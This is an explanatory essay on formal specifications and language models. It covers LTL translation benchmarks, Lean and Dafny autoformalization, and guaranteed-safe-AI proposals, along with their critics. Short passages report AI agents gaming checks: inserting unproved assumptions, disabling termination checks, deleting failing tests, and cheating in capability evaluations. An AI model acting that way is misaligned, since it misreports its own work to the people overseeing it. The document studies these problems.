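A **vacuity check** replaces part of a formula with something impossible and runs the verification again. If G(*w* → …) still passes when the part after the arrow is "false", the light never comes on in the model, perhaps because somebody forgot to include it. The check can also expose the missing "always" if the light is always off when the robot starts, because the faulty ban on entering the laboratory then passes vacuously. But if the light is sometimes on at the start, the formula restricts the robot's first move in those runs, so the pass is not vacuous and the check misses the mistake. It also misses the mistake in the tablet formula, because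 a robot that gives two tablets and then stops satisfies that formula in a way that depends on every part.

A **realizability check** tests whether any controller could satisfy the specification whatever its surroundings do. It finds contradictions such as G(*b* ∧ X ¬*b*), which appeared in four answers in the study of finite traces as the formula for a blue light that alternates between on and off. The formula requires the light to be both on and off at the second step. The check also finds missing assumptions, such as the assumption in the parcel robot example that the warning light eventually goes off. It can't detect a specification that is too weak, because leaving out a G or a whole clause only makes a specification easier to satisfy. A specification with an impossible assumption also passes, because any controller satisfies "if the impossible happens, deliver the parcel".

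**Specification patterns** are ready-made formulas for common requirements, where the author only fills in the propositions. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) collected 555 specifications and found that 92 per cent matched a pattern in its catalogue. Using the pattern for "always responds" prevents an author from forgetting the G, but the author can still pick the wrong pattern or fill in the wrong proposition. Patterns also don't show how two clauses affect each other.

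Language designers can prevent some mistakes by changing the syntax. In the language the Brown students used, *after* meant "next", and several students wrote "red after not red" as they would in English. The software treated the spaces as "and" and accepted a formula that meant something else. After Greenman and colleagues reported this, the board responsible for the modelling language Alloy agreed to treat only line breaks as "and", so such formulas now produce an error.

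**Example traces** let people judge behaviour without reading formulas. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called PICK that starts from a description in ordinary language and several candidate formulas, which may come from a language model. PICK looks for traces that some candidates accept and others reject, and shows them to the user two at a time. It discards a candidate whose verdicts have differed from the user's twice, and can select a candidate only if it has accepted at least one trace that the user also accepted. In the tablet example, a trace with two tablets would distinguish the faulty formula from the correct one.

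In their experiments, novices who used the tool did as well on LTL as people with training. According to the talk by Prasad and colleagues, people with almost no knowledge of LTL needed a median of 8 judgments to choose among three candidate formulas, 10 for seven and 13 for nine. With other methods, according to Mendoza (2026), the number of traces to inspect may grow in proportion to the number of candidates, which becomes impractical when there are many.

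Choosing among candidates works only if one of them is right. PICK can report that the user has rejected them all, which at least prevents a bad choice. But if every candidate has the same fault, traces that distinguish the candidates won't reveal it. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method that builds the formula from the user's answers about traces and replies to questions in ordinary language. The method assumes a limit on the formula's size, and a study with human users is left to future work.

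Ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues (2026) study when a finite set of labelled examples can single out one LTL formula. It can't if formulas may be arbitrarily long, because one could always add an exception for a trace that the user hasn't seen, so some limit on length is unavoidable. The traces also contain only propositions chosen in advance, so a user can't reject a trace because of spilt water if no proposition describes it.

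## How far do language models lower the cost?

Many of the errors in the previous section arose when people translated a clear sentence into symbols, which a language model can attempt in seconds. Researchers call such automatic translation autoformalization. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* explains that people use the word for translating both a claim and its proof. Both jobs now take less work, but the reductions differ. A third job is deciding whether the translated claim is the one its author meant.

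### Writing proofs

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its internal models had formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that this was the last remaining theorem on a 20-year-old list of 100 challenges. Xena is the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been formalizing a different proof of the theorem. Anthropic's version has 13 million lines, about 13 times as many as the seL4 proof.

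Individuals can now do similar work on a smaller scale. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can verify their own papers. In software, *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated workflow that wrote specifications for three real programs and proved more than 1,200 theorems with almost no human labour. The workflow also found bugs in a drone's autopilot.

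Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, give exact costs for small programs. They took 110 programs in Dafny, the language with contracts and an automatic prover, and removed the contracts and everything else the prover needs. The models received the code, a comment describing its purpose, and tests. If verification failed, they received the error messages and tried again. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, working in parallel, succeeded on 108 programs within eight attempts and needed two on average. An attempt cost about 8 US cents, so a typical program cost about 16 cents. The programs averaged only 23 lines of code, but the models were about a year older than the best ones now available.

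A model can make many mistakes in a proof without harm, because the proof checker rejects invalid steps and the model tries again. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore considers proofs one of the best uses for language models. The main exception is cheating. In Dafny, a model can insert a claim as an unproved assumption, switch off the termination check, or delete a failing test. Faria and colleagues instructed the models not to cheat and still recommend that a person inspect the results. The checker can also be faulty, and Lean has had a bug that made false statements provable.

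### What a proof checker cannot check

A proof checker establishes that a proof supports a statement, but it has no information about which statement the author wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*

Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it, so someone trying to prove the theorem would notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement weaker is harder to notice, because the weaker statement may still be true and easier to prove.

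A correct proof can leave much of a program's behavior unspecified. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved it correct. The theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gibibyte, at any compression level, gives back the original. A program that leaves the data unchanged at both steps also satisfies this theorem. The theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller or readable by other programs, and it doesn't cover damaged files. Anyone who needs those properties has to state and prove them separately.

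Sometimes the formal statement accompanying a paper is not the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never claimed it did. One paper contains a claimed proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean file is only one of the paper's corollaries, so the file does not confirm the main result.

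Checking a formal statement can take a lot of work even when a computer has checked the proof. The AI company Axiom produced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list, and he considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

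That reasoning works for a classification because leaving a group off the list would make the theorem false. It doesn't work for most task specifications, which only become easier to satisfy when the author leaves something out.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but are deeply concerned about calls to do it as quickly as possible. They expect that a badly done effort would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

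### Valid, equivalent or intended

Recent models rarely draft specifications with syntax errors, which prevent software from reading them. In the Dafny experiments, about 1 per cent of Claude Opus 4.5's attempts had syntax errors, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-4 from 2023.

Most benchmarks go further and test whether a draft is logically equivalent to a reference written by somebody else. But the reference may not match what the user wants. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result could be 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that occurs more than once. A benchmark whose reference follows the first reading would mark the second as wrong, even if the user meant the second.

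Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested translation from English into LTL in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. A program generated 897 different formulas at random, and rewriting some of them in equivalent forms added 578 more. Fixed rules turned each formula into stiff English, which three language models each paraphrased, giving 5,900 sentence-formula pairs. The models under test had to turn a sentence into a formula that accepts exactly the same traces as the original.

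Claude Opus 4.7 did best, translating 69 per cent of sentences correctly when its prompt included a few examples. GPT-5.5 reached 67 per cent. Claude's score fell to 48 per cent on instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions. Later steps were much more reliable. When an instruction was translated correctly and the synthesis software could handle it, the software found a working controller 97 per cent of the time, and every controller satisfied its formula.

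The 69 per cent probably underestimates how well models translate ordinary requirements. Few people would write formulas as complex as the largest random ones, which have 80 symbols and nine levels of nested temporal operators. In the same experiment, Claude scored 76 per cent on an older benchmark with simpler formulas, for which its creators had reported 95 to 100 per cent.

The test sentences can also be faulty. Bayat and colleagues inspected the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly and rewrote them where necessary. They changed 29 per cent of all paraphrases, which raised the average score by 9 to 11 percentage points. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports a requirement in another benchmark containing the words "if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover". The requirement's meaning remained unclear even with the reference formula.

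Asking several models may not reveal a mistake. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), different models often reversed the "if" and "then" parts of the same requirement, so a majority vote could easily have confirmed the error, as two human reviewers can when they share a misconception.

### From a sentence to an assertion, step by step

Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, try to filter out bad translations. Their system, Monty, translates sentences about Java methods into assertions, which are conditions that a program can check as it runs. One example concerns a method that inserts an element into a list at a given position, called the index. The sentence to translate requires that, for any valid index, the new element is at that position afterwards. Monty processes it as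 follows:

1. A language model receives the sentence and an outline of the code, and writes five candidate assertions.
2. Software discards candidates that don't compile, such as one with an extra bracket. It then runs the method on automatically generated inputs to find out whether each remaining candidate can be evaluated without an error and whether it holds.
3. A language model describes each candidate in English. A model then compares this description with the original sentence, clause by clause and in both directions, and gives a score from −1 to 1. Monty averages eight such scores and rejects candidates below 0.6. One rejected candidate required the index to be less than the length of the list, which wrongly excludes inserting an element at the end.
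4. Monty keeps the highest-scoring candidate that passed the tests and the highest-scoring one that failed them. It keeps both because the sentence may be a correct description of the code or may reveal a bug in it.
5. If both exist, Monty looks for an input on which they disagree and asks the user which result is right. In the example, the two candidates differ only if the inserted element is *null*, Java's value for "nothing".

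The table shows the results with gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 541 tasks. An answer counts as correct if it is logically equivalent to the reference. Monty sometimes gives no answer, so the last column covers only the tasks it answered.

| Tasks | Number | Model's first answer correct | Monty's answer correct | Correct when Monty answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main set | 416 | 85% | 90% | 93% |
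| Code with bugs | 20 | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Deliberately false claims | 66 | 55% | 58% | 61% |
| Sentences written by a person | 39 | 74% | 85% | 87% |

The scores are lowest for false claims. Liu and colleagues suspect that models tend to write assertions that look valid. If so, a model may silently correct a sentence that was supposed to expose a bug.

With stronger models, the filtering adds little. On 96 of the main tasks, GPT-5.5's first answer was correct 85 times and Monty's answer 87 times. For Claude Opus 4.8, the numbers were 87 and 88. The clause-by-clause comparison is also a weak test when used alone. Given one correct and one incorrect candidate, it would score the correct one higher about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

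The experiment barely tested the final step, the only one that consults the user. With gpt-oss, only nine of the 416 main tasks reached it with a correct candidate still available. The "user" was a program that answered from the reference, whereas a real user might not have thought about *null*. A language model wrote most of the English sentences from the reference assertions, so they probably contained more of the necessary detail than a programmer's own comments would.

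### Do models get worse as specifications grow?

Bayat and colleagues combined the results of five models to analyse which properties of a formula make it hard to translate. With the other measures held constant, the odds of a correct translation were about 56 per cent lower when the formula's smallest nondeterministic automaton was one standard deviation larger. For the same increase in other measures, the odds were 35 per cent lower for the size of the formula, 23 per cent lower for the depth of nested temporal operators and 9 per cent lower for the length of the English sentence.

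Models therefore tend to mistranslate the same formulas that take a lot of computation to work with. Sentence length matters much less, just as a formula's length is a poor guide to the size of its automaton. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* similarly reports that every model scored perfectly on one requirement that people had rated hard, and that regular structure mattered more than apparent complexity.

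For the Dafny programs, the models' odds of success fell by about 7 per cent with each extra line of code, 5 per cent with each extra line of annotation and 44 per cent with each extra proof helper, such as a lemma (an intermediate claim that guides the prover). The models failed on two programs, for which the experts' solutions used 4 and 10 lemmas. Difficult proofs were thus a bigger obstacle than long contracts, at least for programs of this size.

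The benchmark *SysMoBench* tests language models on larger systems. Each model reads the source code of a real system and writes a specification of its behaviour. Software then uses recordings of the running system to check whether the specification correctly predicts each next state from the current state and the action taken. In the published results, leading models scored nearly 100 per cent on syntax but only about 46 per cent on these predictions.

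In *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, Dubray (2026) ran the benchmark with four Claude models on three systems. For a spinlock, which lets one thread of a program proceed at a time, all four specifications passed the checks for syntax, internal consistency and safety, but their scores on 28 recorded steps ranged from 21 to 89 per cent. The lowest-scoring specification never left its starting state, so it couldn't violate any safety condition. It scored 21 per cent because nothing changes in six of the 28 steps.

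Dubray then had the models write their specifications in a simpler format. All 40 specifications of the spinlock and a small lock service passed every check. But none of the 20 specifications for an implementation of Raft, a protocol that keeps several computers in agreement, passed at the first attempt. Dubray concludes that the difficulty at this scale is understanding the protocol, and that a better notation can't provide that understanding. Three systems are too few to show how fast accuracy declines.

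No comparable measurement seems to exist for open-ended tasks. In all these experiments, a reference formula, an expert's contract or a recording determines the right answer. To test how accuracy changes as instructions leave out more exceptions, researchers would first need an agreed formal version of an instruction such as "keep the flat tidy".

### Comparing a specification with running software

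Recordings are an attractive substitute for a reference because nobody has to write them. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, July 2026) applied this method to the payment system of a working restaurant. Language models read about 3,000 lines of source code and wrote specifications that had to predict 101 recorded steps. All 15 specifications by Claude Fable 5 predicted every step correctly.

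To score 100 per cent, a specification must match every recorded step of the program, including its faults. A separate analysis found seven gaps in how the program handled failures. In two of the recorded runs, the program accepted $16.80 for an order of $21.80 and marked the order as paid. After a repair to the program, Dubray's handwritten specification, which had matched all 101 original steps, failed on six of 99 new ones.

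To find the gaps, Dubray checked a model of the system against requirements such as "no charge is lost". These requirements came from the code's comments and safeguards, and could not have come from the recordings alone.

The recordings also came from an emulator, a program that imitates the payment company's service. When Dubray queried the company's test service, its reply to a repeated request had a different layout from the one the restaurant's code was written to handle. The emulator used the same wrong layout as the code, so the audit could not detect the mistake. A recovery procedure that worked with the emulator would never have run with the real service.

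Another requirement was missing from the software. An early version of the repair issued refunds automatically, until the owner pointed out that this would let every employee make refunds. Comparing the code, specification and recordings could not have revealed that not every employee should be able to do so.

Researchers cannot record a system that nobody has built. They could film people tidying flats, but the films would not show which other ways of tidying those people would accept or forbid.

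### People working with models

The first studies of people using these tools are small. In *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025), Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg tested 16 undergraduates in 2023 and 2024. The students used the B-Method, which describes a system's possible states and the operations that change them. They wrote one specification without ChatGPT and later another of similar difficulty with it. They had two hours for each, and two instructors graded the results.

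ChatGPT did not make students' specifications more correct. There was weak evidence that it helped them choose state variables and identify operations, but not write the operations. Students who trusted it less tended to produce better specifications. Everyone used ChatGPT in the second exercise, so practice alone could have improved the scores, which makes the lack of improvement more striking. However, the study provides little evidence about current models, which are far better at formal languages.

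Faria and colleagues tested a newer tool with seven master's students who had six weeks' experience of Dafny. Each student did three tasks with the tool and three by hand. The study used a crossover design, in which two groups swapped which tasks they did with the tool, so that differences in task difficulty or student ability would not favour either method. Students succeeded in 85.7 per cent of tasks with the tool and 42.1 per cent without it, and took an average of 6.2 minutes with it and 11.1 without. The 42.1 per cent corresponds to 8 of 19 tasks, but there should have been 21 tasks by hand, so two attempts are probably missing from the count.

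The students received tests that would pass only with a correct specification. Dafny checks these tests using only the contract, not the code inside the method, so a contract that is too weak fails. This is a useful way to validate a specification. The tool saved the work of drafting and proving, but someone who knew the right answers had already written the tests.

The same tests helped when the models worked alone. For 106 of the 110 programs, the models' contracts were logically equivalent to the experts' contracts. One of the other four programs has a method that may return any position where a value occurs, but the model's contract required the first position because the code happened to return that one. A test for this error asserts that the method returns the first position, and the test should fail. Faria and colleagues added such tests for all four programs, and Claude Opus 4.5 then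 corrected every contract.

TiCoder, a tool Lahiri describes, gets tests from the user a few at a time. It generates several versions of a program, looks for inputs that give different results, and asks the user whether a particular result is right. For a program that finds the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. A user who answers "no" has decided that the result should not contain repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgments about AI-written code rose from 40 to 84 per cent. The programs were short benchmark problems, and Lahiri notes that generating enough different versions becomes expensive for larger programs.

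### Two forecasts

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification a normal part of software engineering. For most software, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them, and cheap proofs would reverse this. AI also increases the demand for verification, because people can't review all the code that models write. Kleppmann expects writing the specification to become the hard part, but points out that specifications are much quicker to write than proofs. Models could help by translating specifications between formal and ordinary language, and Kleppmann considers the risk of losing some subtleties manageable.

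Lahiri expects validation to be the limiting cost. Software can help by testing whether a specification accepts the correct output for each example input and rejects deliberately altered outputs. In one evaluation, this method found five faulty specifications that human reviewers had missed. But someone who knows what the program is for still has to supply the correct outputs.

The seL4 figures fit both forecasts. The two specifications took seven person-months, and the rest of the 20.5 person-years went into proofs and proof tools. If models reduced that other work by a factor of a hundred, the total would fall to about nine person-months, including the seven for the specifications. Another hundredfold reduction would save only about two more person-months.

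The seven months don't include the changes to the specifications that the proofs later required. A model could probably make most of those changes now, but whenever a program doesn't match its specification, somebody has to decide which one is wrong.

Kleppmann's forecast is most convincing for systems whose purpose people already agree on. Lahiri reports that AI agents turned the text of internet standards into formal descriptions of 20 network message formats, and other software used those descriptions to generate provably correct programs for reading the messages. Making proofs easier to produce would not have helped Galois with PDF, because the main obstacle was disagreement about how programs should treat faulty files.

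Lahiri also distinguishes autoformalization, which translates a complete text, from the harder problem of formalizing an incomplete request. Partial specifications can still be useful for such requests. For example, conditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in a collection from large Java projects. For "keep the flat tidy", a model could draft hundreds of plausible rules in a few minutes, but the household would still have to read them, settle the conflicts and notice what was missing.

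## Can safety proposals based on specifications bear the cost?

Some AI researchers want to use formal specifications to guarantee that very capable AI systems do no serious harm. This is more demanding than specifying how a household robot should tidy, where a few missing rules are tolerable. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose building AI systems that provably meet requirements set by people, and call this the only path to AI that is certain to remain under control. Under their proposal, even a system that nobody understands could be required to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends.

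Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, place this proposal in a family of approaches that they call guaranteed safe AI. Each approach has three parts:

- The **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The **safety specification** describes which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't, assuming that the world model is right.

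For the parcel robot, the world model would contain the floor plan and the behaviour of the warning light, and the safety specification could be G ¬(*l* ∧ *w*). Dalrymple and colleagues also want the specification to express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. They want the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, so each new term in the specification can enlarge the world model. For example, if the robot must not wake the baby, the world model has to include how loud the vacuum cleaner is and how lightly the baby sleeps.

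Small errors in the world model also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A proof that covers *n* steps guarantees safety in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For a robot that makes one decision per second for an hour, an ε of one in 10,000 guarantees only a 70 per cent probability of safety. To reach 99 per cent, ε has to be about one in 360,000.

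### Eight ways to obtain the specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible sources of a safety specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The table's right-hand column shows where most of the cost would fall.

| Level | Source of the specification | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Harm that nobody tried to rule out |
| 1 | A pool of people judges whether the system is safe | Labour for every judgment |
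| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets | Misinterpretations that are hard to detect |
| 3 | Handwritten formulas for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Gaps in coverage |
| 4 | Logical formulas in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts | Labelling errors |
| 5 | Formulas whose parts AI writes and people audit | Validation |
| 6 | Handwritten formulas for comprehensive properties | Writing, validation and upkeep |
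| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want in any context | All of these, with no known limit |

Level 4 resembles the reward machines that used a vision model as their labelling function. With those machines, wrong labels in 5 per cent of cases roughly halved the robot's success rate.

Software can also try to learn a specification from people's choices or behaviour. This saves writing, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most kinds of data fit several different sets of preferences, even with infinite data. Suppose a robot observes that a family never vacuums after eight in the evening. The reason could be the baby, the neighbours or habit, and what the robot should do when the baby is away depends on which it is. The learned specification is usually also hard to read, so most of the labour saved in writing it goes into validating it.

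Dalrymple and colleagues respond to concerns about the effort specifications require by arguing that most other approaches to AI safety have the same problem, since they also need a formal statement of what the system should aim for. They add that AI can help by suggesting specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates differ.

### Why a safety specification can be short

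Supporters also reply that a safety specification can be much smaller than a description of the whole task. Memory safety in software is good evidence for this. A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes memory outside the areas it may use. The same definition works for a game, a word processor and a web browser, although nobody can state exactly what a browser should do. Memory safety also matters for security. Microsoft reported in 2019 that memory-safety faults caused about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year. Compilers for languages such as Rust enforce memory safety for most code, so programmers don't have to specify it again for each program.

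Robots can have a similar safeguard, called a shield, which blocks any action that could lead to a violation. Suppose the laboratory on the parcel robot's route is a row of five cells with a door at each end. The robot must never be inside while the red light is on, and an amber light comes on three steps before the red one. Software can build the shield as follows:

1. List every combination of the robot's position and the state of the lights, and mark the forbidden ones.
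2. Mark every combination in which each available move could lead to a marked one, depending on what the lights do.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing more to mark.

While the robot is working, the shield blocks every move that could lead to a marked combination. With three steps' notice, the robot can reach a door in time even from the middle cell, so the shield lets it cross. Two steps' notice is too short for that, so the shield keeps the robot out of the middle cell, and it has to find another route. The shield contains nothing about parcels or room 4, and it works with any policy, including one that a neural network has learned.

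These savings have limits. A safe program or robot can still be useless, so somebody has to ensure that it does its job. The shield also depends on the three steps' notice, which is part of the world model. A short statement can also need a long proof. The seL4 team's theorem that no program can change data without permission fits in one sentence, but its proof builds on the years of work spent proving functional correctness.

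### A pumping station and a flat

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has run a programme on guaranteed safe AI since 2024. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, suggests a formally verified firewall as a demonstration. Power grids and water systems used to send commands over dedicated wires but now often use the internet, where attackers can reach them. Such a firewall could protect the pumps at a waterworks, for example.

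Two propositions are enough for an initial vocabulary: *f* means that the firewall forwards a command to the pumps, and *a* means that the command has a valid digital signature from the control room. Software can determine exactly whether each is true.

**Formula.** G(*f* → *a*) requires that the firewall forward only commands with a valid signature.

The world model can allow attackers to send any sequence of bits at any time, so nobody has to predict what they will do. It still has to assume that they can't forge a signature or steal the key, and that the processor works as its documentation describes.

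To validate the formula, a reviewer looks for behaviour that it permits but the waterworks would not. For example, an attacker could record a genuine command to stop the pumps and resend it at night, when its signature would still be valid. Numbering the commands and forwarding each one only if its number is higher than all previous ones prevents this. A firewall that forwards nothing also satisfies the formula, so the waterworks needs a second requirement that genuine commands get through.

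**Upkeep.** A second pumping station needs another key, but the formula stays the same.

The broad case is a household robot, one of the examples Dalrymple and colleagues give. Their specification for it, written in ordinary language, requires that no harm come to people.

Let *h* be a term in the specification's vocabulary meaning that somebody suffers harm. No sensor detects harm, so the specification writer has to break it down into a list with no natural end, which includes burns, falls, poisoning, allergic reactions, distress and loss of privacy.

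**Formula.** G ¬*h* is even shorter than the firewall's formula, because all the difficulty is in the labelling function.

Suppose the robot leaves a pan on the stove with its handle sticking out, and an hour later a toddler pulls it down. To rule this out, the world model has to cover toddlers as well as pans, and somebody has to decide whether the robot caused the burn. Dalrymple and colleagues note that researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm and causation, but that neither is easy to formalise in general. They suggest allowing for a range of possible human behaviour instead of predicting it. But if the model lets people do anything, as the firewall's model does with attackers, almost no action is provably safe, because somebody might drink the cleaning fluid the robot has just put away. If the model restricts what people do, somebody has to justify the restrictions.

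To validate a specification's list of harms, reviewers have to think of harms it omits, and they may disagree about those it includes. For instance, they might disagree about whether a robot harms its owner by pouring a fourth glass of wine or by refusing to.

**Upkeep.** The author has to revise the list and the model when the family gets a dog or a grandparent moves in.

The author could replace "harm" with easily measured conditions, such as a limit on the force of the robot's arm and a ban on carrying hot liquids. The specification would then be as manageable as the firewall's, but it would no longer cover the pan. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such substitutes may track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a capable system optimizes for them.

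### What can happen to the things left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove how much damage an incomplete objective can do under certain assumptions. In their model, *L* numbers describe the state of the world. Each measures something people value, and more of each is always better. Resources are limited, so getting more of one thing eventually requires giving up some of another. The designer gives a robot an objective that includes fewer than *L* of the numbers, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase that objective as far as the resources allow.

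Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every number that the objective omits is at its minimum. If an omitted number were above its minimum, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes, so the state would not be final.

Their second theorem determines when this must leave people badly off. Suppose, in invented units, that *t* measures how tidy a flat is and *k* measures how well the robot looks after the family's belongings, with negative values for damage. Resources limit *t* + *k* to 10, and the family's welfare is −2^(−*t*) − 2^(−*k*), so each further unit lost lowers welfare more than the one before. At *t* = 5 and *k* = 5, welfare is about −0.06. The table shows what happens if the robot maximizes only *t*.

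| Lowest possible *k* | Final *t* | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −1 |
| −10 | 20 | −1,024 |
| −20 | 30 | about −1 million |

The family's welfare falls without limit as the robot becomes able to do more damage. The theorem applies only if nothing can make up for an extreme loss. Formally, for every level of welfare *u*, the set of achievable states with welfare of at least *u* must be closed and bounded. If welfare were *t* + *k*, every gain in tidiness would fully compensate for the damage, and leaving out *k* would do no harm.

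The result also assumes that the robot never stops optimizing, that it is powerful enough to reach extreme states, and that nobody revises its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better if they update the objective from time to time, or if the objective can refer to the whole state of the world, for instance to penalize side effects. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the result among works that consider limiting a system's power to optimize.

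In this model, a safety specification differs from the objective because a system can satisfy it completely and gain nothing by going further. Dalrymple and colleagues require this to relieve the pressure to optimize. In the example, the safety rule *k* ≥ 0 would keep welfare from falling below about −1. But the robot still maximizes its task objective, so it may sacrifice anything that neither the task nor the safety rule mentions, such as the baby's sleep. A safety specification can therefore leave out many things that people value, but not those that the task could push to a disastrous extreme. The list of things it must cover is shorter than a full task specification, though there is no general way to tell when the list is complete.

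Mistakes in what an objective includes can be as damaging as omissions. The reward for being near room 4, for example, led the parcel robot to wait outside the door forever. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for an intermediate stage can have this effect if the agent has to wait a long time after reaching its goal before it can earn anything more.

### Do AI agents exploit such gaps?

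Current AI agents exploit gaps between a task and the test for it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every capability evaluation the institute ran. A model can appear to have completed a difficult task when it has instead exploited a weakness in the task or its environment.

Training agents to respect the purpose of a task may take less work than closing every gap in its specification, but cheating would have to become very rare. If an agent cheated in only 1 per cent of runs, the chance that it cheated at least once in 100 independent runs would be 63 per cent.

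Formal proofs would prevent one kind of cheating. Dalrymple points out in ARIA's interview that a proof has to cover every case, whereas an agent can pass a set of tests by handling only the cases they contain. But an agent that has to supply a proof can still exploit anything the specification permits by mistake. For example, if nobody had thought to number the commands to the waterworks, an agent could resend an old one without violating the formula.

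### Is a complete specification of harm impossible?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove that no specification of harm can ever be complete. In the proof, *O* is the true verdict on whether a situation is harmful, and *I* is the information in the specification. The entropy *H*(*O*) measures, in bits, how uncertain the verdict is before anyone consults the specification. The mutual information *I*(*O*;*I*) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem states that

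*I*(*O*;*I*) < *H*(*O*)

so some uncertainty always remains.

*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) argues that the information a specification provides about a verdict, *I*(*O*;*I*), is always less than the verdict's entropy, *H*(*O*). Young derives this from the data processing inequality, which states that processing data cannot add information about its source. But information theory establishes only that *I*(*O*;*I*) can't be greater than *H*(*O*), and the two are equal whenever the specification determines the verdict. Young excludes this case by arguing that harm is external to the specification and therefore contains information that the specification lacks. This assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove, since a specification can contain all the information about something external to it, just as an address book can contain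 all of a friend's phone number.

If people disagree about harm in ways nobody can predict, no fixed specification will match all their judgments. Young's example is a hospital that can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. Medical facts alone don't determine which choice does less harm. An institution with the authority to decide could still adopt a rule, as legislators do for traffic.

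Safety also doesn't require a complete specification, because a specification can prevent harm by forbidding more than necessary. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely situations, of which 100 are harmful. One specification blocks 300 situations, including all the harmful ones. Another blocks 95 harmful situations and nothing else. Young proposes *I*(*O*;*I*)/*H*(*O*) as a measure of how well a system is aligned, with higher values for safer systems. The first specification scores 0.41 and the second 0.90, although the second lets five harmful situations through and the first none.

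Overly strict specifications also prevent the system from using harmless situations, 200 of them in this example. Whoever writes the specification also needs some way of knowing that the 300 forbidden situations include all the harmful ones. Young's alternative is to build limits on speed, force and reach into a robot's hardware. These limits are themselves a narrow safety specification, and they forbid many harmless actions.

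### What the critics dispute

Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds have published two of the most detailed critiques of guaranteed safe AI, and supporters have replied to both. Some of the objections in these critiques are about the effort needed to write specifications, but several are about world models or proofs.

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to find faults in the landing software of the Mars rover *Perseverance*, but this guaranteed nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20 per cent of the risk in Mars missions to software. Supporters reply that a world model can be imprecise and still be true, for instance if it states only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation, and according to ARIA's *Funded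 projects*, the programme's theory teams aim to make such models possible for a wide range of domains. Monitors can also compare the model with events and switch to a cautious backup system if the two diverge. Hatfield-Dodds considers it unrealistic to expect over-approximations that are both sound and informative. On this disagreement about modelling, the waterworks firewall is evidence for the supporters' view, while the household robot favours the critics.

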